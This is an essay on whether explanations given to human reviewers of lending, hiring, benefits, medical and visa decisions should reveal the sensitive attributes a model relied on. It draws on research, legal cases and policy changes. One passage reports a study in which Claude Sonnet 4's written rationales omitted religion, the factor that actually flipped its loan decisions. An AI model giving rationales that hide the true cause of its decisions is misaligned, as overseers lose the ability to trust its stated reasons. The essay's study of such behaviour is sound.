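# Should explanations given to human overseers disclose the sensitive attributes a model relied on?

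## What an explanation to a human overseer can reveal

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use predictive models to help decide whether to grant a loan, interview a candidate, release a prisoner on parole or start a treatment. Often a person reviews the model's recommendation before it takes effect, and the software gives the reviewer some explanation of what the recommendation was based on. The model may have relied on a sensitive attribute, which is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or disability, whose use in decisions the law restricts or many people think wrong. (Lawyers call it a protected attribute if a law names it.) The designer of the review screen then has to decide whether the explanation should mention that attribute.

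### How a model comes to rely on a sensitive attribute

A model relies on sex most directly when its training data has a column for sex and it learns a weight for that column. Lenders' records in the United States usually lack such a column, because the law keeps sex out of credit decisions. To study the problem, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, took about 14,000 loans from the lending website Prosper and added an invented gender to each borrower. They assigned genders so that 40% of women's loans and 60% of men's were repaid on time, and the rest late. A model trained on those records learned to rate women lower.

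Even without a sensitive attribute among its inputs, a model can rely on it through a proxy, a feature that is not itself sensitive but carries information about one that is. Goyal and colleagues built another version of their model that received the borrower's university instead of gender, and some of the universities were women's colleges. Attending one of these had a correlation of at least 0.27 with gender, while no other numerical feature exceeded 0.014, so the model could recover much of the old pattern from the college name. Zip code can likewise be a proxy for race, and length of credit history for age. For this reason Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, reject the idea that a model is fair because it does not use the attribute. They add that using the attribute does not necessarily make a model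 unfair, since in some real cases including race or sex has left the disadvantaged group better off.

The third route came with language models, which read whole documents and can infer the attribute from the text. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 such models on pairs of job applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced the White-named applicant 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favored the Black-named applicant, by up to 3.01 points. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that markers of identity in a user's wording were also enough to shift the answers. The models recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants,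 and higher salaries for women than for men.

A name is arguably just another proxy, but there is a practical reason to treat inference from text separately. When a model works from a table, a designer can go through its fixed list of inputs one by one, but a cover letter has no such list.

### Bars and sentences

Explanations come in two main forms. One is feature attribution, which shows how much each input contributed to the model's output, usually as a bar chart. The contributions can be exact for a logistic regression, the simple model that Goyal and colleagues used, because it multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the products. Each product is that input's contribution. More complicated models need an approximation. One popular method, LIME, makes many small changes to the case, records how the output changes and fits a simple additive model to the results. Another,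 SHAP, averages each input's effect over the different orders in which one could add the inputs. For text, these methods highlight words in color. Schoeffer and colleagues used LIME to explain predictions of whether a short biography belonged to a professor or a teacher. The word "research" was highlighted in the color for professor and "students" in the color for teacher, with deeper shades for larger contributions. Each of these explanations covers a single case, though averaging them over many cases gives some picture of the whole model.

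A written rationale is a language model's account of its own decision, often given as step-by-step reasoning before the answer. It need not match what caused the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model refused one and approved the other. The rationale for the refusal described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the rationale for the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. Neither gave religion as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor an unverbalized bias if it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cites it as a justification in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion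 in 12.4% of those cases.

### A worked example: one loan, four bars

Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and a logistic regression predicts whether she will repay on time. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default. Zero means even odds, and a total of $z$ corresponds to a repayment probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For simplicity, the model starts from zero, uses four inputs and recommends refusal whenever the chance of repayment is below 50%. The table shows the complete explanation and a version without the bar for sex.

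| | Full explanation | Sex bar removed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Loan amount | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Employment | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Sex | −0.8 | (not shown) |
| Sum of the visible bars | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Chance of repayment implied by that sum | 47.5% | 66.8% |
| Model's recommendation | Refuse | Refuse |

The sex term multiplies the model's estimate of the applicant's odds of repayment by about 0.45. Without that term, the total would be +0.7 and the model would recommend approval. Hiding the bar for sex doesn't change the model, so it still recommends refusal even though the visible reasons add up to approval.

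However, a large bar doesn't always change the decision. If the same woman had a higher income, worth +1.9 instead of +0.9, her total with the sex term would be +0.9, a 71% chance. The model would still lower her score by 0.8 for being a woman, but she would get the loan.

The direction of the bias here is illustrative. Recent language models have mostly shown the opposite bias. Arcuschin and colleagues gave seven of them a loan task, and five favored women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points without citing sex as a reason. A reviewer would face the same question about disclosure if the bar showed +0.8.

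### Who reads the explanation

A frontline reviewer, such as a loan officer, recruiter or parole board member, sees the model's recommendation on a single case and accepts or overrides it. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish corrective overrides, which reverse mistaken recommendations, from detrimental overrides, which reverse sound ones. Accepting a recommendation can also be right or wrong. A loan officer who overrides every recommendation to refuse a woman a loan will correct some errors and create others. An explanation improves accuracy only if it lets the officer distinguish mistaken recommendations from sound ones.

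An auditor examines many of the system's decisions together, without deciding any single case, and can therefore notice patterns that are hard to see in one decision. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. Only the White-named applicant got a yes in 953 of those pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in the other 443. That is a clear bias, but a recruiter reading the applications one at a time, with no matched application to compare, would have had almost no chance of spotting it. An auditor can also run tests that no reviewer has time for, such as changing one line in thousands of files.

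### The attribute, the reliance and the overall bias

People who argue about disclosure often conflate three kinds of information that a reviewer might have. First, the reviewer may see the attribute in the application, from a line for sex, a first name or a photograph, without learning anything about the model. Second, case-level disclosure shows how the model relied on the attribute for one applicant. From the bar at −0.8, the loan officer can see that sex lowered this woman's score, and by how much. Third, model-level disclosure describes the system as a whole, usually with a figure such as the share of women and of men whose loans the model approves.

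Any of these can occur without the others. In the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, every participant read the same biographies, but only one group saw gendered words such as pronouns highlighted as reasons for the model's predictions. Goyal and colleagues separated all three. In one arm of their study, each loan profile listed the applicant's gender, and some participants also saw bars showing how much weight the model had put on it. After ten profiles, everyone in that arm read that the model had approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women. In the arms that used a proxy, the profile and the bars named a university instead of gender, so a participant could see exactly how much the model relied on the university and still miss that it was related to gender. Some of those participants therefore also saw a chart of how strongly each university was associated with being a woman or a man.

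A written rationale can show a reviewer that the model noticed a sensitive attribute without showing whether the attribute affected the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics far more freely than the other models did, writing notes such as "Shanice (likely underrepresented minority based on name)". In loan cases, it would mention the applicant's background and dismiss it as irrelevant to the underwriting.

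Model-level figures can show a disparity between groups, but not which individual decisions should change. In each round of the study by Goyal and colleagues, two of five women and three of five men were approved. Approving one more woman would equalize the approval rates, but the rates don't identify which of the three refused women that should be.

This information might influence a reviewer through what psychologists call anchoring and priming. Anchoring happens when a first figure or recommendation shifts later judgment toward it. A loan officer who first sees "47.5%, refuse" may end up closer to refusal than one who starts with the bare file. Priming happens when mentioning an idea makes it more active in someone's mind. A bar labeled "sex" could lead the officer to apply a stereotype about women and money that would otherwise not have affected the decision.

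### Measuring and naming the unfairness

The 40% and 60% above are the raw material for demographic parity, which means equal rates of favorable decisions across groups. Researchers often express it as a ratio:

$$\text{parity} = \frac{\text{share of women approved}}{\text{share of men approved}} = \frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 0.67$$

A value of 1 means equal rates. The measure doesn't reflect who would repay, so some studies, including one by Schoeffer and colleagues, compare the groups' error rates instead.

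The ratio is usually judged by the four-fifths rule from American employment regulation. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The loan model's ratio of 0.67 fails this test. With 60% of men approved, the model would have to approve at least 48% of women to pass. Goyal and colleagues applied the rule to loans, although it was written for hiring and promotion, and it may not last even there. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on June 9 that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the act in the workplace, planned to finalize its rescission of the guidelines' interpretive portions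 in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the White House was reviewing the proposal. The ratio remains a convenient summary even if the rule is withdrawn.

Under American law, the model might discriminate in two ways. Disparate treatment, as the employment law firm Ogletree defines it, occurs when an employer intentionally treats a person less favorably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice falls more harshly on a protected group without adequate justification. Very roughly, a weight on sex raises a concern about disparate treatment, while a weight on women's colleges raises one about disparate impact. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended its credit rule, effective July 21, 2026, to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize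 disparate-impact liability, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have sued to overturn the change, Consumer Finance Monitor reports.

### Three answers

Some argue that the reviewer should see the sensitive attributes, because a loan officer who can override the model cannot use that power well without knowing that sex lowered the score. Others favor blinding, which removes the attribute from what the reviewer sees, because the knowledge can distort the officer's judgment and only the other reasons should count. Supporters of split disclosure would give the officer the non-sensitive reasons and an auditor the full ones, because finding a bias that shows up only across many decisions requires someone who reviews many decisions.

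## The case for telling the reviewer

A bank that has a loan officer review a model's recommendations expects the officer to catch some of the mistakes. Supporters of disclosure argue that if the model marked a woman down for her sex and the review screen leaves this out, the officer can correct the bias only by accident, and will otherwise approve a biased recommendation.

An officer who can see the bar for sex can subtract it, as in the worked example, and identify the women whose refusal depended on it. Group approval rates would only give the officer a reason to worry about every refused woman.

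Hiding the bar also doesn't hide the applicant's sex. Her name is usually on the file, so the officer can still apply whatever views they hold about women and money. All the officer loses is the information about the model. (This argument fails if the bank removes the name and every other clue as well, but few files are that clean.)

Supporters also argue that approving a decision without knowing its grounds isn't oversight. When a refused applicant complains, the bank can reply that a person checked the decision. But an officer who didn't know the grounds has only confirmed that the model produced the refusal, and might not have signed if the screen had listed the applicant's sex among the reasons. The European Union's AI Act draws on a similar idea when it requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output.

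Overriding a model's use of a sensitive attribute doesn't always correct a factual error. In the loan records that Goyal and colleagues constructed, women repaid on time less often than men, so an officer who removes the sex term will forecast repayment slightly less accurately. The officer is refusing to hold a group's average against one applicant. In medicine, sex can be a good reason for a different recommendation, and overriding it could hurt the patient. A reviewer needs to see the attribute to decide whether to override it, but seeing it isn't enough to make that decision.

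All of this assumes that reviewers override the model, and in some systems they often do. WISeR is a Medicare pilot in which AI screens requests for advance approval of treatment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a personal blog post that draws on press coverage, reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If those figures are right, clinicians approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. They may have been correcting ordinary errors, such as a misread diagnosis, which a reviewer can spot in the patient's file. Bias is harder to catch because the file usually doesn't show whether the model gave weight to race.

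### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" to look for errors and possible fraud in applications for childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses government documents and the findings of the Dutch data protection regulator to reconstruct how the model worked. It gave each application a risk score. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. Civil servants then reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but they couldn't see the information behind the scores. They therefore had little way to tell whether a parent's score was high because of foreign nationality or because of an implausible claim.

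When a family was flagged, the authorities suspended its benefits and demanded more evidence, and parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. A missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution was enough for the authorities to take back everything they had paid, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labeled a fraudster by officials owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically found intent or gross negligence, and the parent lost the right to repay in installments. Families went into debt, and some lost their homes. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. The Dutch cabinet had resigned that January, after a parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented. The cabinet admitted that the authorities had been more likely to investigate people with a foreign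 or second nationality.

Supporters of disclosure argue that officials carried out thousands of reviews without a chance to object to the model's use of citizenship. They would have needed no statistical training to understand a line reading "not a Dutch citizen: raises risk". Another reason careful work on each file was no substitute is that even very small mistakes were enough to condemn a family. An official who opened a flagged file would often find one, and the score would then look justified. The discrimination lay largely in whose files the officials opened, which they couldn't see from inside a file.

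It is less clear that the officials would have objected if they had known. The tax authorities had to show that fraud detection paid for itself, which according to Amnesty International gave them an incentive to seize money whether or not the accusations were correct. Amnesty also says that choosing nationality as an input suggests the authorities already associated ethnicity with crime. An official who made the same association might have read the extra line as a good reason for suspicion. The repayment rules were also just as harsh for families the model had flagged for a sound reason.

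Amnesty's remedy goes well beyond improving what officials see on screen. It asks the government to ban data on nationality and ethnicity, and proxies for them, from risk scores used to find suspects, to stop using opaque systems in high-risk settings such as fraud detection, and to explain decisions to the people affected. I think it is roughly right to say that keeping officials uninformed removed one safeguard from a system that had few others.

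### Two numbers on a kidney report

In one case from American medicine, readers could see the attribute all along. Laboratories use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. For about two decades, the standard formulas also included race. Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, more creatinine in their blood at the same measured level of kidney function, so the formulas raised the estimate for Black patients, by about 16% in the 2009 version. Because laboratories often didn't know a patient's race, many printed two results on the same report, one for African American patients and one for everybody else.

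An adult who isn't yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. With the 2009 formula, a blood sample that gave 18 for a White patient gave about 21 for a Black patient of the same age and sex, so only the White patient started to build up waiting time.

The double result was a better explanation than a bar chart because it showed the effect of race on this patient's number, in the units doctors use, without anyone having to ask. Medical students and kidney specialists could point to it and ask why race was included. They argued that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology, and that the adjustment delayed specialist care and transplants for Black patients. Some hospitals dropped the adjustment on their own. In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society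 of Nephrology recommended a new formula without race, and in 2022 the national transplant network barred hospitals from using the race-based estimates to list patients.

From January 2023 the network also required transplant hospitals to look for Black patients on their lists whose waiting time would have started earlier without the race term, and to have the lost time credited to them. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years. Openness helped with this step too, because the formula was public and a hospital could recalculate an old blood result. An old report with both values might already contain the answer. It's hard to imagine an equivalent repair for the Dutch risk scores, because their own users knew so little about them.

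Disclosure worked slowly, though. Doctors saw the two numbers for years, and most of them used the one that matched the patient. The eventual fix came from committees that changed the formula for everyone, not from doctors who overrode it for individual patients. The change also reduced accuracy, since the new formula tends to give results that are a little low for Black patients and a little high for others. The case is good evidence that frontline readers can raise an alarm about a sensitive attribute if they can see it, but weaker evidence that they will correct individual decisions.

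### A disclosure rule for hospital software

Most predictive tools in hospitals don't show their use of race on the result. In December 2023, the Biden administration issued a federal rule, known as HTI-1, that was meant to let users look this up. From January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, with federally certified health-record software had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Many of these covered who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, what data it had learned from and how well it performed. Others covered whether the tool used race, ethnicity, sex and several other personal characteristics as inputs, and what the developer had done to make its output fair.

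A doctor could learn from the model card that a risk score used race. But the card didn't have to show how race had affected a particular patient's score, so it gave the doctor much less to act on than the old kidney report had.

HTI-1's requirement will stand for only a few more weeks. The health department's technology office, ONC, proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and, in the words of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would "fully remove" the model card requirements. ONC released the final version on October 26, 2026. It cut only 14 criteria but still removed the model card requirements, as Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. It also removed the program's risk-management requirements for developers of these tools. The rule takes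 effect on December 28, 2026, apart from a few provisions that start on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice to Congress from the Government Accountability Office.

ONC's reasons for the change pose a problem for supporters of disclosure. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC added in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters agreed that clinicians were not the main readers but said the cards served the hospital teams that buy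 and monitor the software.

Clinicians rarely opened a 31-item document about a tool's general properties during care, but I wouldn't conclude from this that they ignore information about sensitive attributes. A single line next to the patient's score would take them almost no time to read, and HTI-1 never required one. Still, the episode counts against letting developers put the facts behind a link and assuming that the reviewer has read them.

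### How a group-specific prediction can correct a reviewer

Reviewers, like models, have biases, and one argument for telling reviewers about group differences is that it can reduce those biases. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) makes this argument with a mathematical model of a reviewer who sees a person's group, holds a prior belief about how the groups differ, and receives a machine's prediction.

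Say the reviewer has to estimate people's scores on a test. The reviewer believes that women average 55 points and men 65. Write $d$ for this believed gap, women minus men, so $d = -10$. In fact women average 61 and men 59, so the true gap is $t = +2$. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

Suppose first that the machine is group-blind and predicts the overall average, 60, for everybody. The reviewer's overall average was also 60, so the reviewer's estimates don't change. If the machine had predicted 70, the reviewer would have raised the estimates for women and men equally. A group-blind prediction contains no information about the difference between the groups, so the gap in the reviewer's estimates stays at $d$.

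Now suppose that the machine predicts separately for each group, 61 for a woman and 59 for a man. The reviewer combines each prediction with the prior belief about that group, and puts a weight $w$ on the prediction and $1-w$ on the belief. The gap becomes

$$(1-w)\,d + w\,t, \qquad \text{where} \quad w = \frac{\tfrac{n}{2}\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tfrac{n}{2}\tau^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of past cases the machine learned from, half of them from each group. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much individual scores vary around their group's average, and $\tau^2$ measures how unsure the reviewer is about those averages. The weight on the machine, $w$, grows when there is more data or the reviewer is less certain. If the standard deviation is 20 points for individual scores and 10 points for the reviewer's uncertainty, then 12 past cases from each group give $w = 1200/1600 = 0.75$.

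| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's belief | 55 | 65 | −10 |
| True averages | 61 | 59 | +2 |
| Reviewer's estimate after the group-blind prediction | 55 | 65 | −10 |
| Reviewer's estimate after group-specific predictions | 59.5 | 60.5 | −1 |

When a human makes the decision, the group-specific prediction removes nine-tenths of the gap between women and men. If the machine decided alone, the group-specific prediction would instead introduce a gap of 2 points, while a group-blind one would produce no gap.

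Gillis and colleagues prove a general version of this reversal for reviewers who believe a gap is larger than it is or imagine one where none exists. They show that when the gap is real but smaller than the reviewer believes, the group-specific prediction, with enough data, makes the reviewer's decisions both more equal and more accurate, so the usual trade-off between those two aims disappears.

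By the same formula, disclosure widens the gap in the reviewer's estimates when the reviewer starts out underestimating the true gap. If the reviewer believes that women average 59 and men 61, while the true averages are 55 and 65, then $d = -2$ and $t = -10$. With the same weight of 0.75, the reviewer ends up at 56 for women and 64 for men, which widens the gap from −2 to −8. The estimates become more accurate, but women do worse as a result.

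Whether that is a good outcome depends partly on where the true gap comes from. The proofs assume that the machine's data record whatever it predicts without bias. If past discrimination had lowered women's recorded scores, the reviewer would learn that bias from the model. In the loan records of Goyal and colleagues, the repayment gap is 20 points, so a loan officer who began by assuming no difference and gave the model the same weight of 0.75 would come to believe in a gap of 15 points.

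The model also applies only to biased reviewers who are mistaken about the groups and willing to learn. Someone who dislikes lending to women won't change their decisions on hearing that women repay. The whole argument depends on the reviewer knowing which group the person belongs to, because otherwise the reviewer can't apply a mistaken belief about that group.

### The math-test experiment

Gillis and colleagues also tested the idea on people. They recruited 1,241 participants online to guess how well adults had done on six math questions, drawing on the results of 396 adults from an earlier study. Each participant saw up to 12 profiles giving a test-taker's age, gender and education, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each profile also showed an average score from similar test-takers, which stood in for the machine's output. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six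 versions of this average. It covered all test-takers, those of the same age group, or those of the same age group and education, and in each case it either pooled women and men or covered only the test-taker's own gender.

Women had done better than men on average. But when the researchers weighted the profiles to match the test-takers as a whole, they found that participants who saw the pooled averages had guessed lower scores for women than for men. With the gender-specific averages, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. All three pairs of versions showed this pattern, across 14,248 guesses in total.

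The researchers' explanation for this is more complicated than the formula. Women in this group were less likely than men to have a four-year college degree. When profiles were balanced for age and education, participants given the pooled averages rated women and men about equally, so they weren't marking women down compared with similar men. They seem to have misjudged how education relates to math scores among women and among men, which lowered their guesses for women as a whole. On the balanced profiles, the gender-specific averages made the guesses more accurate but widened the difference between women and men, this time in women's favor.

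The researchers label the experiment "preliminary and incomplete" in the September 2023 version of the paper. I take it as a sign that group-specific information can move reviewers' estimates toward the facts, but not as a measure of how much bias it removes in practice. Guessing strangers' math scores for a small bonus also differs somewhat from deciding on a loan.

A larger gap between this work and the question of disclosure is that the researchers varied the prediction rather than the explanation. Their participants received different numbers depending on whether the average accounted for gender. A loan officer who sees the bar for sex gets the same recommendation as before, but also learns that sex lowered it. The officer could treat the bar as evidence about women and move toward the model's view, as the formula describes. Or the officer could treat it as a fault and subtract its effect,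 which is what supporters of disclosure usually have in mind. These responses push the decision in opposite directions, and only experiments that vary the explanation can show which is more common.

### Bias is easier to see in an algorithm

One psychological finding gives some reason to expect the second response. In *People See More of Their Biases in Algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024), participants rated things such as Airbnb listings or drivers. They then judged how much bias about characteristics like race, gender and age showed in their own ratings, or in ratings that the researchers attributed to an algorithm trained on their ratings. They saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings even when the two sets were identical, and even when they had a financial incentive to report what they really believed.

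The difference appeared for attributes that should have been irrelevant, such as race, but not for relevant ones, such as reviews from other users. Participants were also more likely to correct ratings for bias when they thought an algorithm had produced them.

Many lending and hiring models learn from past human decisions. A loan officer who would deny ever holding an applicant's sex against her might readily object to a model that does, even if the model learned to do so from officers like this one. Disclosing the model's reliance on sex would then expose a bias that the officer would never find by introspection.

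This effect may not be specific to algorithms. Participants saw about as much bias in other people's ratings as in those of an algorithm trained on their own ratings, so people seem to miss bias mainly in themselves. That distinction hardly matters for a reviewer, because the recommendation on the screen is never the reviewer's own. A bigger difference between the study and real reviews is that the researchers asked participants directly about bias, while nobody asks a loan officer about it at the moment of decision unless the explanation on the screen mentions it.

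## The case for keeping the attribute from the reviewer

A reviewer who learns that race lowered someone's score may conclude that the model is faulty or that race is a good reason for a low score. Supporters of blinding fear that naming race in an explanation will encourage the second conclusion. They can point to *Buck v. Davis*, a Texas death-penalty case that the US Supreme Court decided in 2017. A psychologist made the prediction in that case, but the jury received it much as a loan officer receives a model's recommendation, with a list of the factors behind it.

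### What Duane Buck's jury heard

Under Texas law, the jury that convicted Duane Buck of capital murder could sentence him to death only if the jurors agreed that he was likely to commit violent crimes in the future. Buck's own lawyer called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, to testify on that question. According to Justia's summary of *Buck v. Davis* (2017), Quijano concluded that Buck was unlikely to be dangerous, but also said that Buck was statistically more likely to act violently because he was Black.

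Quijano's report covered several statistical factors. Under race, he wrote "Black: Increased probability" and added that Black people were overrepresented among violent offenders. Courthouse News reported that his testimony referred to race only twice, once under questioning by each side. But the jurors asked to see the expert reports during their deliberations, and they sentenced Buck to death.

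The report resembled a feature attribution. It listed the inputs, gave the direction of race's effect and included an overall prediction, which favored Buck. The jury rejected that prediction. Nobody can know how much the entry for race influenced the jury, but supporters of disclosure expect a reviewer to discount a factor like this one, and these jurors may have given it weight.

Two decades later, the Supreme Court ruled six to two that Buck's lawyer had violated his right to counsel by presenting this evidence. "No competent defense attorney would introduce such evidence about his own client," Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, as quoted in the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Grants Relief to Texas Death Row Inmate Duane Buck*. Texas had argued that the testimony was brief and that other evidence of Buck's dangerousness outweighed it. Roberts rejected this argument, writing that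 "Some toxins can be deadly in small doses," The New York Times reported.

The National Association for Public Defense explains why the Court thought two mentions could do so much harm. The jurors had to speculate about the future, and an expert appeared to be offering them "hard statistical evidence" to guide them. The statistic also matched a powerful stereotype of Black men as prone to violence. And prison couldn't change Buck's race, though the jurors could have expected the danger shown by his earlier violence to fade there, because that violence had occurred in romantic relationships with women, which he was unlikely to have in prison.

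The Court held that Buck's case could be reopened because race may have played a part in his sentence and because of how Texas had handled similar cases, as SCOTUSblog explains. It didn't find that race had decided the sentence. Texas had admitted in 2000 that it was wrong to let a jury weigh Quijano's testimony about another defendant's Hispanic background. Its attorney general then identified six more cases with testimony from Quijano and agreed to new sentencing in all of them except Buck's.

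The case helps answer a common objection to blinding, that reviewers usually know the attribute anyway. Buck's jurors could see throughout the trial that he was Black. Quijano added the claim that Buck's race made him more dangerous, and presented it as science. A loan officer who reads "Mrs." on an application likewise knows the applicant's sex, but hasn't yet seen a number from the bank's own software showing that her sex counts against her.

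Supporters of disclosure can reply that Quijano presented race as a valid predictor, whereas a review screen could present its use as a mistake. But ordinary feature attribution charts don't mark any factor as improper, so the officer sees the same kind of bar for sex as for income. The bank could add a warning label, but if it knows which factor needs one, it could also remove that factor from the model.

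### Knowledge that a reviewer may not use

Suppose the law or the bank's own policy forbids the loan officer to consider an applicant's sex. The decision has to rest on income, loan amount and employment. Supporters of blinding conclude that the bar for sex in the explanation can't give the officer a proper reason to refuse or grant the loan, and that at best the officer will ignore it.

An officer doesn't need to see the bar in order to cancel it. The correction, which is to add back the 0.8 in the worked example, is the same for every woman who applies, so software can make it exactly before any officer opens the file. Officers would make it unevenly, since one might add back the whole 0.8, another only half, and a third might conclude that women are bad at repaying loans. (Laboratory experiments on priming and anchoring give some idea of how often people react in that last way.) Human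 judgment is more useful to a bank for tasks such as working out whether an employer's letter is genuine.

The argument applies only to decisions in which the attribute must not count. A doctor may properly consider a patient's sex when choosing a treatment, and so can use the information. The argument also assumes that the bank corrects the recommendation itself. If the bank only deletes the bar, the officer still sees "47.5%, refuse", a figure that includes the effect of the applicant being a woman.

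### The Home Office's colored ratings

British visa officers worked for five years with a rating of that kind. From 2015 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, sorted visa applications with software called the streaming tool. David Bolt, the official inspector of the immigration system, described it in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020). The tool was a database that gave each application points for the applicant's nationality, recent immigration abuses by similar applicants, and details such as age, occupation, travel history and reason for travel. The points produced a rating of Green, Amber or Red, for low, medium or high risk. Assistants entered the details, and an officer then considered the rated application and decided whether to grant the visa.

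Officers already knew the applicant's nationality. The rating combined it with the other factors into an official assessment of risk, so an officer couldn't tell from a Red rating how much nationality had contributed.

An earlier report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), had warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool". It described a danger of confirmation bias, in which officers might unconsciously look for evidence that agreed with the color rating and give too little weight to evidence against it. The working conditions made this more likely. Managers expected an officer to decide 70 to 75 visit visas a day, and in November 2016 the average in Istanbul peaked at 137, or just over three minutes each. Managers' checks concentrated on decisions that went against the rating, so an officer who followed it was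 less likely to hear about a mistake.

The Home Office strongly disputed the warning, and its figures show that officers didn't refuse every Red application. Bolt's two reports give these shares of applications granted:

| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon visit visas, early 2017 | over 96% | over 80% | nearly 50% |
| Indian applications, 2018 internal review | not given | 88% | 65% |
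| African visitor visas, 2019 | 99.5% | not given | 55% |

We can't tell from these figures how far the colors swayed officers. If the tool measured risk at all well, Red applications would have included more weak ones, and officers would have refused more of them even without seeing a rating. Bolt also watched an officer grant two Red applications after examining the evidence. He was less sure that officers judged every Green application on its merits, because they had so many to decide and refused so few.

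The color affected how officers handled an application, whether or not it changed their opinions. By the time of the 2020 report, officers needed a manager's approval to grant a Red application, or to refuse a Green one without further checks or adverse information. Croydon expected officers to decide 54 Green visit applications a day but only 22.5 Red ones. A traveler whose nationality raised the rating to Red therefore faced closer scrutiny and needed two officials to agree to the visa. Some officers told inspectors that the tool had "dumbed down" their role, while managers insisted that it only pointed out known risks and left officers to assess the evidence.

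The Home Office suspended the tool in 2020 after legal action by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group. According to EIN, an immigration-law information service, the two groups argued that the tool was designed to discriminate by nationality and so breached the Equality Act.

Both sides of the disclosure debate can use this case. Supporters of disclosure can say that officers might have resisted the color ratings if they had seen the points for nationality. Bolt also wanted more openness, though mainly toward applicants and the organizations that deal with the Home Office. Supporters of blinding can answer that an officer who saw the points would still have needed a manager's signature to grant a Red application, and might have remembered an official statistic about, say, Nigerians when the next Nigerian applied. But the case weakens the argument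 for blinding only the explanation, because the color still reflected nationality even though officers saw no breakdown of the score.

### Hiding names from French employers

The best field evidence on blinding comes from hiring, where governments have tried removing names from job applications. These trials tested what happens when a person decides without knowing the attribute, as a blinded reviewer is supposed to, though they didn't involve a predictive model.

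France passed a law in 2006 requiring firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous résumés, but never issued the regulations to enforce it. Instead, the public employment service ran a voluntary trial in 2009 and 2010, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) used as a randomized experiment in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*. The service invited firms that had asked it to screen applicants, and 62% agreed, 1,005 firms in all. For each vacancy, an agent first picked out suitable applicants. The researchers then randomly assigned the vacancy, so the employer received either all ordinary résumés or all résumés without the name, address, sex, nationality, age, photograph and family details.

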